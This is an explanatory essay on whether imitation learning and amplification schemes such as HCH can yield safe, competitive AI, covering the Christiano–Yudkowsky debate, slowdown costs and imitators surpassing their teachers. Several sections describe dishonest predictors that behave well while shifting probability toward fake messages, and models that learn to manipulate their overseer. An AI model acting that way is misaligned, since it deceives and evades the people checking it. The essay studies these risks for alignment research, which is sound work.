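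Another participant argued that learning methods that favour simple explanations will tend to pass over a full description of a brain, because it is enormously complicated. A comparatively simple agent that understands the world could work out much of what people are like from how they evolved and how they live, so training should start to favour such an agent before AI masters tasks that need equally sophisticated reasoning. The participant could not name a concrete milestone for this shift but thought that the models of 2022 had not reached it. A critic replied that such an agent might be simple to describe but slow to run, and a network can do only a limited amount of computation for each prediction.

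Yudkowsky's objection is weaker if models become useful while they still work by copying human steps, because a developer could then have a helpful imitator without first building a superhuman system. Christiano's evidence supports this for early language models, but it cannot show what will happen as predictors improve.

### When prediction costs no more than simulation

The AI researcher Cole Wyeth accepts the actress argument and looks for conditions under which it would not apply. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) starts from brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed copy of a particular brain. An emulation of a trustworthy person would presumably care about much the same things as that person. Nobody can scan a brain in enough detail, so Wyeth wants to reach something equivalent by imitation learning.

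Each run of a simulated person produces one possible response. Training, however, usually scores a prediction by the probability it gave to the person's actual response, and estimating that probability from simulations can take a great many runs. If the probability were 1 in 1,000, a developer who simply counted outcomes would need about 100,000 runs to estimate it to within roughly 10 per cent. Training therefore rewards a system that can get the probabilities some other way, and such a system might be much more capable than the person it imitates.

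Predicting a deterministic agent takes no more computation than simulating it once. The agent always does the same thing given the same starting state and inputs, so one run gives both a sample and the correct prediction. Wyeth argues that if prediction is easy enough, training might settle on a plain simulation because an actress would have no advantage.

Real people seem unpredictable partly because observers cannot see their brain activity. The writer of the list of primes, for example, is perfectly predictable to anyone who has seen their notes. Wyeth therefore proposes giving the learner recordings of the person's brain activity along with the situation. Very recent recordings would reveal a decision the person had already made, so the developer would supply older and older recordings as training went on. The learner would have to start from scratch, because a large existing model might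 already be much smarter than the person.

These measures all make development harder. The developer needs extensive brain recordings, gives up the head start that existing models provide, and has to build a training environment so controlled that the learner never needs to predict anything except the person. Wyeth does not know how hard it would be to build such an environment. The proposal shows that imitation need not be harder than simulation in principle, but it has not been tested experimentally, and it would further delay an already slow route to capable AI.

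### Fourteen million days of human thought

Yudkowsky recalled a scheme Christiano had described to him for a developer who has powerful predictors but cannot tell which are honest. The developer trains a million predictors, varied enough that at least one has faithful prediction as its only goal. When they disagree, a real person supplies the answer, and the developer discards the predictors that were wrong. A dishonest predictor might behave well for years, but the checks would continue for as long as the system ran.

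Yudkowsky tried to work out how many checks this would take. He imagined a bureaucracy of human imitations that exchanges a quadrillion messages (10¹⁵), and an attacker who can corrupt its output by replacing a billion of them (10⁹). The attacker is one of the predictors. To make the replacements possible, it has to give fake messages a probability of 10⁹/10¹⁵, or one in a million, and it takes this from the genuine ones. Whenever a person supplies a genuine message, the dishonest predictor has therefore given it very slightly less probability than an honest one did. After N checks, its credibility relative to the honest predictor has fallen to

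(1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ ≈ e^(−N/1,000,000).

A million checks reduce it by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Seven million reduce it by e⁷, or about 1,100, which gives Yudkowsky's odds of roughly 1,000 to 1.

Yudkowsky then doubled the figure to allow for luck. A predictor could bet heavily on the outcomes of ten events as uncertain as coin tosses. It has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right, and if it does, it gains 1,024-fold on a predictor that gave every outcome even odds. Among a million dishonest predictors, about a thousand could gain this much. Cancelling their advantage takes another seven million checks, for a total of 14 million. He was unsure of the calculation and suspected that each bad predictor might need 14 million checks of its own.

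In each check, a person thinks for a day. Yudkowsky hoped for a scheme that needed only about 100 people whom everyone trusted, and he thought even that was a lot to ask. At one check each per day, 100 people would need 383 years to complete 14 million checks. A million people could finish in two weeks, but someone would have to find a million people trustworthy enough to copy. Finding the disagreements was also a problem, because the only method he could see was to compare the predictors' probabilities for every possible message. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 lower-case letters and spaces.

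Christiano's best guess was that a constant number of checks per bad predictor would be enough, under plausible assumptions. He gave no proof, but the number could be small. If a dishonest predictor gives a particular fake message a probability of one half, and a person is asked at that moment, the predictor loses half its credibility. Ten such checks reduce it about 1,000-fold. Yudkowsky's attacker avoids this by giving every message only a small chance of being fake. The number of checks needed also depends on how fragile the bureaucracy is. If an attacker had to corrupt 1 per cent of the messages to do damage, about 690 checks would give odds of 1,000 to 1 against it.

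A constant number of checks per predictor can still add up to millions when there are a million predictors, unless each check eliminates many predictors at once. Christiano said that a real need for a million people would not rule the plan out. By the time of the exchange, he had already become pessimistic about large collections of predictors for other reasons, and preferred to inspect and verify a system's reasoning. The 14 million figure is therefore an objection to one scheme, though it shows how much work it can take to get faithful imitation out of systems that nobody trusts.

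### How many months a slowdown costs

Running a million predictors in place of one would also take a million times as much computation. Yudkowsky said that no project was likely to have a millionfold advantage over its rivals, but that he could take an interest in a scheme with a slowdown of about 20 to 1. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought that even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed".

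A slowdown matters because of the time that rivals gain from it. If the effective computation available to leading projects doubles at a steady rate, a safe project that needs S times as much as its rivals reaches the same capability later by

lag = doubling time × log₂(S).

Effective computation here combines the number of chips with the efficiency of the methods that run on them. A twofold slowdown causes a delay of one doubling time, a fourfold slowdown causes a delay of two, and so on.

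| Slowdown | Lag if computation doubles every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 20 months | 3.3 years |
| 20-fold | 13 months | 26 months | 4.3 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |

The three-month figure is only an illustration. At that rate, Christiano's limit and Yudkowsky's differ by three months, much less than their wording suggests. In 2022 Yudkowsky guessed that five other projects would be able to destroy the world about two years after the leading one could. A two-year lead would offset a 256-fold slowdown if the doubling time were three months, but only a fourfold one if it were twelve. So whether a careful project can tolerate a slowdown depends on how fast the field is moving and how far ahead the project is.

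Rapid progress shortens these delays but doesn't make them harmless. A project that is tenfold less efficient is always 3.3 doublings behind, whether those doublings take ten months or three years, and its rivals' systems are stronger by the same amount either way. Christiano's strictness makes sense for a safe system that has to compete year after year. Yudkowsky was thinking of a project that uses its lead once, to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and such a project can be inefficient as long as it gets there first.

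The formula assumes that extra computation can make up for the whole handicap. But computation cannot replace a missing idea, and the formula would not cover the 14 million checks, because human working days do not double every three months. It also assumes that the safe project's resources grow as fast as everyone else's and that rivals do not use their better systems to speed up their own research, which would make the real lag longer.

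Its most doubtful assumption is that S stays the same. Suppose the safe project needs S × C¹·⁵ computation to match an unrestricted project that uses C. The lag then grows by six months for every year that the rivals advance. Wyeth argues that an emulation could become modestly superhuman by running faster on more computers, but that human brains are inefficient and have no built-in way to improve themselves rapidly. Wyeth therefore concludes that pure imitation carries a significant alignment tax, and guesses that the tax is more than a constant factor. The outlook would be better if the tax were a constant factor, because people might trust emulations more than other AI and give them a larger share of the world's computers.

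### Copies of Bob

A 2021 online discussion of a proposal by Hubinger tested the argument about delay with a hypothetical person called Bob, whom everyone trusts to want good things for humanity. If a computer could run Bob's brain at a million times normal speed, he would have a million years to think in one calendar year. He could presumably use that time to work out how to make the world safe from dangerous AI. Nobody can copy Bob's brain, but developers might train a model to respond as he does and then run it fast.

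Yudkowsky replied that a copy good enough to do whatever an army of Bobs could do would arrive "many years after the world otherwise ends". He said rougher copies would come sooner but would kill everyone if developers scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. In another participant's restatement of Yudkowsky's position, the main risk comes from the copying, even if the errors are random, and anyone who can make the errors small enough has already built a general AI, by a harder method than a rival used years earlier. Yudkowsky said this was closer to his view.

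Hubinger accepted this as an answer to straightforward imitative amplification. He thought a model that merely behaved like Bob was clearly unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train, because it might be pursuing a different goal that produced the same behaviour. He had in mind a model that was actually trying to imitate an amplified Bob, and he hoped researchers could describe simple agents that would do this safely. Even if someone could amplify the real Bob, Hubinger expected the result to be superhuman but probably not fully competitive.

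"Many years" is a strong claim, and nobody in the exchange calculated the delay. At a three-month doubling time, a five-year delay would require a slowdown of about a millionfold. Yudkowsky must therefore have expected an enormous slowdown, slower progress, or a long wait for ideas that nobody yet had. The last seems the most natural reading, since he compared the copy with the easiest way of building a general AI.

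One participant defended imitation by arguing that an exact imitation of alignment researchers is at least as likely as the researchers themselves to find a way of making AI safe, and may have more time. This holds only if the imitation is correct and the copies do the same kind of research as the originals, rather than answering fragments of questions in a tree such as HCH. The copies must also exist before somebody deploys a dangerous system, and Yudkowsky denied that they would.

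### Paying for the delay by agreement

The third premise of the competitiveness objection is that the builders of unrestricted optimizers will not wait, but coordination could change that. Wyeth suggests pausing the more dangerous kinds of AI research and running emulations of researchers at perhaps 100 times normal speed to solve the remaining problems. Without a pause, the emulations would have to learn how to improve themselves without losing their values while rivals pulled ahead, which Wyeth thinks would be very hard.

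A commenter asked what would happen if Corporation A used only emulated people while Corporation B built minds from the ground up. People can hold about seven items in working memory, and B's systems might hold a million. Wyeth replied that regulators could forbid B's methods, that A's emulations might bring the tax close to zero and keep an early lead, or that a small team of emulations might take some decisive action to end the contest. He thought the emulations could work this out for themselves. But they can do so only after somebody has built them, and the objection concerns competition in the years before that.

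How long a pause would have to last depends on how much the safe design slows development. If rivals stop and the safe project's resources keep doubling every three months, ten months would make up for a tenfold slowdown and five years for a millionfold one. If the slowdown grew with capability, the gap would open again after the pause, unless the emulations had found a remedy by then. Another commenter wanted a pause of several decades before anyone tried emulation. Wyeth doubted that governments could maintain a very long pause, because enforcement becomes harder as computers get cheaper. If the price of computation halved every two years, a forbidden project that initially cost $1 billion would cost about $31 million after ten years, and inspectors would have many more possible builders to watch.

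Yudkowsky had little faith in this reply. In 2018 he said that accommodating a millionfold slowdown would require nearly perfect worldwide surveillance by great powers far more competent and trustworthy than the real ones. Christiano saw their disagreement as almost entirely technical. Pausing for about a year to cover a 20-fold slowdown is a much smaller request than the one Yudkowsky dismissed, but as of December 2026 no general pause on unrestricted optimizers is in force.

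## Whether a system trained only to imitate can surpass its teachers

All these estimates of delay assume that an imitator can catch up given enough time or computation. If it could never do better than the people it copies, no pause would be long enough. An imitator can outperform every one of its teachers. It might do so by averaging out their individual errors, combining knowledge that no single person has, running faster or in more copies, or extrapolating to a demonstrator more skilled than any in the data. Some of these bring larger gains than others, and some take the system beyond what any person would do.

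### Averaging out errors

Suppose 25 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 13 of them are, which has a probability of

Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.85, summing from k = 13 to 25.

If 25 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly and they vote independently, the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time. With 101 people, the figure rises to about 98 per cent. But if all 25 learned the subject from the same faulty textbook and always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, so voting gains nothing. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 25 independent voters is right about 15 per cent of the time.

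*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains how an imitator can reproduce the effect of this kind of vote without anyone designing it to. A model that has learned the 25 people's answers perfectly gives "yes" a probability equal to the share of people who said yes. If it picks its answers at random with those probabilities, its expected score is the average of the people's scores, 60 per cent, which can't exceed the best person's score. But developers can lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its most likely output. Near zero, the model almost always gives the majority's answer.

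Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained networks to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them a board or the rules. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Players normally score about 95 per cent of the available points against opponents rated 500 points lower, so the network limited to 1000 was much stronger than players with that rating.

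The network limited to 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random blunders, but that the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 is more than random blunders. In common positions, the stronger players' moves also varied less, which left less to average out. For the network limited to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points per position, though the g, in a few positions, was much larger. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

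Averaging can still make a model much more accurate than the people it imitates if those people make different errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world of people, places and other things. Each expert knew 20 per cent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. For a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common.

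### Combining what different people know

People tend to write about what they know, so an imitator can learn law mostly from lawyers and hydrology mostly from hydrologists. Suppose a lawyer and a hydrologist are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. Each would score 60 per cent on a test split equally between the fields. If 80 per cent of the text on each subject comes from the expert in it, a model that samples from their answers scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent, even without lowering the sampling temperature. If both write equally about both fields, the model scores 60 per cent, and if each writes mostly about the other's field, it does worse than either.

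Abreu and colleagues found the same effect in their fictional world. Even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, a model could answer almost every question, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own subjects.

Questions that no single expert can answer are harder. For example, one expert might know where a fictional person was born and another might know who governs that town, but neither knows who governs the person's birthplace. After training on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts did know, a model correctly answered 34 per cent of the two-step questions that none of them could, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote down the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, it got more than 60 per cent right. Each step was then something that one of the experts knew. This fits Christiano's view that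 models do much of their useful work by reproducing the steps a person would write down. Abreu and colleagues note that their experiments do not test whether a model can discover skills that nobody in the data has.

### Cunningham's model

The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, built a mathematical model of when imitation works better than the people it copies. A question is a list of features q₁, q₂, …, each equal to +1 or −1, and its true answer is

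a = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + qₚwₚ,

where the weights w describe how the world works. People see the answers to some questions and estimate the weights. The imitator sees only what people write down, and makes its own estimate from that.

Suppose two gardeners measure how much a plant grows in a month. One always plants in the sun, and finds that the plant grows 8 centimetres with water and 4 without. The other always waters, and finds that it grows 8 centimetres in the sun and 6 in the shade. Neither knows how much it grows in the shade without water. A system trained only to predict what the gardeners write can answer this by combining their notes. Lack of water reduces growth by 4 centimetres and lack of sun reduces it by 2, which leaves 8 − 4 − 2 = 2 centimetres. This answer would be wrong if the two effects did not add up, for example if a plant with neither water nor sun died.

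The model also shows when imitation does not help. If there is only one gardener, who writes down everything she has seen, an imitator that starts from the same assumptions ends up with exactly her beliefs. If she leaves out some observations, the imitator will generally do worse than she does. An imitator can also do worse than a gardener who knows the answer if others write about things they do not know. Suppose the second gardener guesses that a plant in a dry, sunny plot will grow 1 centimetre. An imitator that gives both gardeners equal weight will predict 2.5 centimetres, although the first gardener knows the answer is 4.

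Cunningham lists five sources of superhuman performance. Three are averaging out noise, drawing on specialists and interpolating between people's knowledge, as in the case of the dry, shady plot. A fourth is that an imitator may have better prior assumptions than people, so it might find a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. Asked where Venus will be on a certain date, it might still give the astronomers' mistaken answer, but it might give the right one if the developer has it continue a record of what observers saw that night. The fifth is tacit knowledge. People can often recognize a good summary or a pretty picture without being able to make one, and a system that has learned their judgements can search for something they would rate highly.

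How impressive it is for an imitator to surpass its teachers depends on the standard. Cunningham's weakest standard requires the imitator's error to be no larger than the average person's. A stronger one compares it with the error of the best single person, and the strongest with that of whoever is best on each question. Averaging and specialization can meet all but the strongest standard, which requires interpolation, better assumptions or tacit knowledge. In 2023 Cunningham found little clear evidence that imitators had met the strongest standard, partly because many tests treated human answers as correct by definition.

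### Running faster or in more copies

An imitator that runs faster than the person it imitates can do more thinking in the same time, as long as it does not have to wait for an experiment or for somebody's reply. This could make it very valuable even if it never has an idea that the person would not have had.

Extra copies of one person help less than extra people. The copies share that person's knowledge and misconceptions, so a vote among 25 of them removes only random errors. Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, makes a similar point about large language models (LLMs) trained on human judgement. A user can learn from one query what an expert would think about a problem, but further queries add much less.

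Extra attempts help much more if someone can recognize a success. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one solution. AlphaGo Zero shows how much extra computation can add when a system can tell good results from bad ones. Silver and colleagues gave it a rating of 3,055 when it played the move its network rated most likely, and 5,185 when it searched through possible continuations. The search used the rules of Go to determine where each move led, and a network that had learned from finished games to estimate who was winning. Someone thinking about economic policy has no comparable way to predict and judge outcomes. Copies that divide a problem between them, as in HCH, may achieve more than copies that each attempt all of it.

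### Extrapolating to a better demonstrator

A developer could also label each chess game with its players' ratings, train a model on players rated from 1000 to 1500, and then ask it for the moves of a player rated 2000. The model might continue some trends correctly, such as making fewer blunders. But stronger players also see combinations that weaker players miss, and the weaker players' games may contain too little information for the model to learn them. Zhang and colleagues gave their networks no rating labels, so their experiment did not test this method.

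Robotics researchers have also tried inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a demonstrator's goal so that the robot can learn to achieve it better than the demonstrator did. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) cites earlier work that uses this approach to extrapolate beyond poor demonstrations. The method does not inherently limit the robot to human performance, but the robot is then maximizing an inferred reward rather than simply imitating. If the inference is slightly wrong, the robot may do very well at something the person did not want.

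Sometimes it is easier to improve the demonstrations. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, studied three robot tasks, such as moving a plate of eight small tomatoes without spilling any, that human remote operators completed in at most 10 per cent of attempts. An AI coding agent wrote software to block or correct commands likely to cause failure, then revised it using recordings of earlier attempts. With the final version, operators succeeded in 70 to 90 per cent of attempts. Robots that learned from the recordings succeeded in 60 to 70 per cent, with the same software still correcting their commands.

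The robots therefore did much better than people working alone, but no better than people using the software. This resembles imitative amplification, where the model also learns from a person who has help. But Song and colleagues kept whichever version of the software produced the most successes, so part of the gain came from this selection.

### The better predictor was the weaker player

A Go network trained to imitate human moves predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero but played worse. After three days of training, it correctly predicted 54.3 per cent of moves in a set of professional games, against 49.0 per cent for AlphaGo Zero. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts AlphaGo Zero about 500 rating points ahead, and attributes its lower prediction accuracy to its choosing the best move even when the professional had played a weaker one.

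AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, so some of what it had learned still applied to human play. A larger version, trained for 40 days, was stronger still and also predicted more of the professionals' moves (51.3 per cent). A system can therefore become both stronger and more human-like for a while, even without being trained to imitate.

The comparison probably overstates imitation's disadvantage in general. The imitator learned from amateur games and might have been stronger if it had learned from professional ones. Go also suits reinforcement learning unusually well.

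### Whether human data sets a limit

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, extend the lesson of Go to AI in general. They argue that imitating people can produce competence in many fields but probably not superhuman intelligence in most of the important ones. They say that developers have used up most of the high-quality human data, or soon will, and that this data by definition lacks theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Training on human ratings does not solve the problem, because the system cannot discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, using rewards such as exam results or the measured strength of a new material.

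Silver and Sutton also warn that an imitator inherits its teachers' mistakes. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event as the work of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond both ways of thinking by testing their ideas against the world.

This history also suggests the best reply to their argument. Physicists replaced Newton's mechanics by noticing failed predictions, running experiments and changing their minds. All of this is human behaviour, so a good enough imitation of a physicist with a laboratory would do it too. It would start with its teachers' mistakes, but also with their methods for finding and correcting them. A system needs contact with the world to make discoveries, but this does not mean its developers have to train it on rewards. However, the imitator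 must be able to keep learning from what it finds, as physicists do over years of research.

Human data is also less separate from the world than Silver and Sutton suggest, because people write down measurements and experimental results as well as opinions. Cunningham's example of the astronomical records depends on this. A model trained on such records might find something the people who kept them missed, although it is hard to say how often.

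Cunningham's view of existing systems has nevertheless moved closer to Silver and Sutton's. In 2026 he wrote that LLMs trained on human judgement had rarely gone beyond human expertise, while those trained against real-world results could extend it. One of his examples is AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly modify a program to improve it, and which found a more efficient way to schedule work in Google's data centres and new algorithms in mathematics and computer science. These examples are good evidence that optimizing for results can produce discoveries, but weaker evidence that imitation cannot, because nobody gave a pure imitator the same problems and resources.

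Even if the reply to Silver and Sutton is right, it only partly answers the competitiveness objection, because rivals can use human data too. AlphaProof, a program that reached a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. Reinforcement learning then generated another 100 million. An unrestricted optimizer can therefore start with everything an imitator gains from averaging and combining human work, and then also train for results. To compete, the imitator has to be good enough that this extra training makes little difference.

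### Which gains keep the safety guarantee

Averaging and combining work best with many different teachers, but the case for exact imitation depended on choosing one trustworthy person. The most common action in a crowd is only as trustworthy as the crowd. A developer could keep the guarantee by averaging many answers from one trusted person, but this would remove only that person's random mistakes. It would be more useful to let the trusted person consult a model that has learned from the crowd, and to imitate what the person does with its help. The person would then have to judge whether the model's advice was good.

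An imitator that always takes the trusted person's most common action will never take a rare one, so any single step should be at least as safe as the person's own, but the safety of long tasks is less certain. Suppose the person takes the most common action 60 per cent of the time, independently at each step. The person would take it 40 times in a row only about once in 750 million attempts (0.6⁴⁰), but the imitator does so every time. So although each step is ordinary, there may be no record of where the whole sequence leads.

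When an imitator combines knowledge from several people, the guarantee holds only in a looser sense. Neither gardener would have made the forecast for the dry, shady plot, but either would have made it after reading the other's notes. That is reassuring enough for a factual answer, but less so for a plan that draws on the knowledge of a chemist and a locksmith, because each might have refused to help if they had seen the whole plan. Running an imitator faster doesn't change what it does in a given situation, but a person who thinks 100 times as fast as everyone else is in a situation that no demonstrator has experienced.

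The more a developer selects for results, the weaker the guarantee becomes. If the developer takes the best of 100 attempts by an exact imitator, any harmful output becomes at most 100 times as likely as in a single attempt. Something the person would do once in a billion attempts would happen at most once in 10 million. Training a system to maximize a reward has no such limit, whether the reward comes from measured results, people's ratings or a guess about what the demonstrator wanted. Extrapolation gives up the guarantee even without a reward, because the system copies a person who has never existed. The developer therefore has no experience of how that person would behave.

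## Whether many short-lived human imitations can do superhuman work

Imitative amplification combines many imitators, each doing a small piece of the work, so no single imitator has to surpass its teachers. HCH is the limit of this process. How useful the method is therefore depends on whether many people who each think briefly can together match, and then exceed, what an expert does in years.

### Why the workers have to be short-lived

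A developer who wants to copy a person thinking for a day needs many records of people thinking for a day. In a year of 250 working days, 1,000 employees could produce 8 million examples of 15-minute tasks, 250,000 of a day's work, about 12,000 of a month's work, or 1,000 of a year's work. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, Christiano limited each simulated person to one day because nobody could collect enough month-long examples.

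The limit can be much shorter than a day. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research non-profit that tested these ideas with human participants, gives each worker 15 minutes. A worker can leave notes for a successor or pass parts of the task to others, but cannot spend a month learning a subject first.

Researchers call this way of working factored cognition. It divides a complex mental task into self-contained pieces, each of which a worker can complete without knowing the whole task. A group can always match its best member by letting that person do everything, so its success is evidence for factored cognition only if no member did a large share of the thinking.

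### A bureaucracy that nobody understands

When Yudkowsky asked what such a system would look like before distillation, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and the room as a whole converses in Chinese. Yudkowsky pointed out that this person cannot express a taste in food when the room orders from a restaurant. In the same way, a worker's good intentions affect only what the worker understands. If the whole system understands something that no worker does, the workers' good intentions do not necessarily make the system good.

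His extreme case is a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time and can run any program. Honest, kind people could operate its parts while it ran a program that harmed everyone. Letting them overrule the instructions would not help, because none of them would know what a given symbol was for.

Ought's taxonomy confirms that a tree of short-lived workers can do this. If workers can delegate questions and pass on references to data they have not read, each one can carry out a single step of a Turing machine. Derek Elkins, an Ought engineer, later came close to demonstrating this with a question-answering program that remembers how a person handled each kind of question and repeats it. As Ought (2018) reports, he answered questions about two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The program could then evaluate any expression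 in that language without him, including ones that never finish.

So a tree of simple workers has no limit on what it can compute, given enough of them. This result does little to support Christiano's case, because the proof uses the workers as machine parts. Yudkowsky compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. To be both capable and safe, the tree has to reach difficult conclusions through steps that the people taking them understand.

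Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimizes for the wrong result. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them into a more capable system without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could end up running a harmful optimizer, and that the method would then have failed.

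This reply answers the charge that he had confused the parts with the whole, but he still has to show that useful work can be done without introducing harmful optimization. Ordinary habits could introduce it. For example, a manager might ask several copies of a model for a plan and stop as soon as one looks good. Distillation then trains the next model to produce whatever wins the manager's approval fastest. One critic of the method expected that after a few such rounds the models would be very good at manipulating the manager, even though nobody had meant to train them to do so.

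The alignment researcher John Wentworth described a similar process inside a single tree. If each person asked ten questions, six rounds of amplification would imitate a tree of 111,111 people. If one in 10,000 of them wrote something false but gripping, the tree would contain about 11 such messages. People at each level decide which findings to pass on, and the most gripping ones are the most likely to be passed on. The person at the top may then read a message that got there because it was persuasive, even if everyone below was honest.

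Ought's taxonomy notes that a large computation can fail even though no worker makes a visible mistake. It proposes letting workers call up the whole tree as data and ask others to examine it. But the examiners also have only 15 minutes each, so they can understand a large computation only if the method already works. Examination might still succeed when the computation is somewhat smaller than the tree examining it. Christiano needs roughly this, since he wants each generation of the system to check a weaker one.

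### The challenge to invent Hessian-free optimization

Christiano asked Yudkowsky to name something that Christiano's kind of system could not do. Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

Training a network means adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its error. Picture the error as the height of a landscape and the numbers as a position in it. The standard method, gradient descent, measures the slope and takes a step downhill. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, explains why this can be very slow. In a long, narrow valley, the slope points mostly across the valley, while the lowest point lies further along the floor. Large steps bounce between the walls, and small steps make almost no progress along the floor.

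In a valley whose height is 50x² + ½y², with x measured across it and y along it, the slope changes 100 times as fast across the valley as along it. If each step is a fixed multiple of the slope, that multiple has to be below 0.02, or the steps will keep overshooting the valley floor without getting closer to it. Each step then covers less than 2 per cent of the remaining distance along the floor, so covering 99 per cent of the original distance takes at least 228 steps. Newton's method also uses the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. It takes longer steps, relative to the slope, in directions where the curvature is lower, and it reaches the bottom of this valley in one step.

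The table of all the curvatures is called the Hessian. It has a row and a column for every number in the network, so a network with a million numbers has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The Hessian-free method avoids writing the table out. To find the effect of the Hessian H on a direction d, it measures the slope ∇f at the current position θ and again a tiny distance ε away in that direction:

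Hd ≈ (∇f(θ + εd) − ∇f(θ)) / ε.

The conjugate gradient method can find a good step using only a series of such products. Martens used it to train deep networks and got better results than the leading method of the time. He rarely needed more than 200 steps, while gradient descent takes tens of thousands. Each of his steps took far more computation than a gradient descent step, because it could involve hundreds of these products.

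Yudkowsky imagined workers who start out knowing arithmetic, are clever enough to learn algebra within a day, and stop at the end of that day. He asked how any number of them could invent this method, unless they were blindly operating a machine that ran a smarter mind. He admitted that the method had gone out of use, but he chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison, like acceleration for a second derivative, that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Even if such a comparison existed, he doubted that anyone who didn't know calculus would come up with it.

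Parts of the method are easier to divide among workers than this suggests. The valley picture explains the problem without calculus, and the formula for Hd needs only subtraction and division once someone has supplied the slopes. A worker who knew algebra could apply the formula and perhaps check it.

The design as a whole is harder to divide. Martens writes that existing versions of the method did not work for neural networks, or were hopelessly impractical, until he had made a series of changes. One concerned the training data. Calculating each product on all the data would take too much computation, so he used a sample and kept it fixed throughout each run of conjugate gradient. A worker responsible only for the data might sensibly draw a new sample for every product, which would ruin the method because conjugate gradient relies on the curvature staying the same from one product to the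 next. To see this, a worker has to understand both the data handling and the procedure that uses the data. A good manager could put this requirement in the instructions, but only after somebody had discovered it.

Christiano said the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. Inventing such an algorithm was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he wanted to find simpler tasks on which their predictions would differ. He thought amplification could do things that seemed to him harder than inventing the algorithm, but he was not sure what Yudkowsky would consider harder.

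### Improvement without a score

Christiano offered AlphaGo's cycle of search and learning as a model of amplification. Yudkowsky replied that the rules of Go keep this process reliable because they determine who has won.

He contrasted it with a network that plays slightly better the longer it runs but has no access to game results. Suppose its first guess plays at a rating of 1500, and every 100 further cycles halve the distance to 2000. It plays at 1750 after 100 cycles and at 1875 after 200. A developer could train a second network to begin where the first one was after 100 cycles. This saves time, but if training only copies the network's own later outputs, the rating still never passes 2000. Yudkowsky saw a tradeoff between safety and capability here. Because amplification uses no outside score, it preserves the person's values but can reach only what the person could eventually have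 worked out.

Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting the person think for as long as they liked, but he did not consider this a strong objection. He expected that even people who each had only a short time would eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do nice things. But he understood the real plan to use workers who were duller than the average person and lasted a day, and he was not sure they would ever invent fire or the wheel.

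The history of science gives Christiano some support, since people who began with simple arithmetic reached calculus by leaving notes for one another. However, each of them could study for years, and many could test their ideas against the world. Workers in a tree of one-day imitations can also leave notes, but none of them can study for more than a day, and they can run experiments only if someone provides a way to do so.

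The toy problems on which Christiano and colleagues tested amplification are directly relevant to the comparison with Go, because their system improved without external reward. In the network-distance task, for example, the distance from A to B is zero if they are the same point, and otherwise one more than the shortest distance to B from any of A's neighbours. A model that starts with random answers and is given no correct distances will soon be right about neighbouring points if it keeps applying this rule and learning from the results. It can then use those answers to get points two steps apart right, then three, and so on.

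A system that only consults itself can therefore improve a great deal, provided the rule for splitting questions already determines the right answers. In these experiments, a fixed algorithm supplied that rule. Wentworth later complained that the successful papers on problem factorization had picked tasks that were easy to decompose and hard-coded the decompositions, which is true of this paper. The models are also very small by current standards, so the experiments are mainly of historical interest. They show that a network can learn from a good decomposition, but they don't test whether people have good decompositions for unsolved problems.

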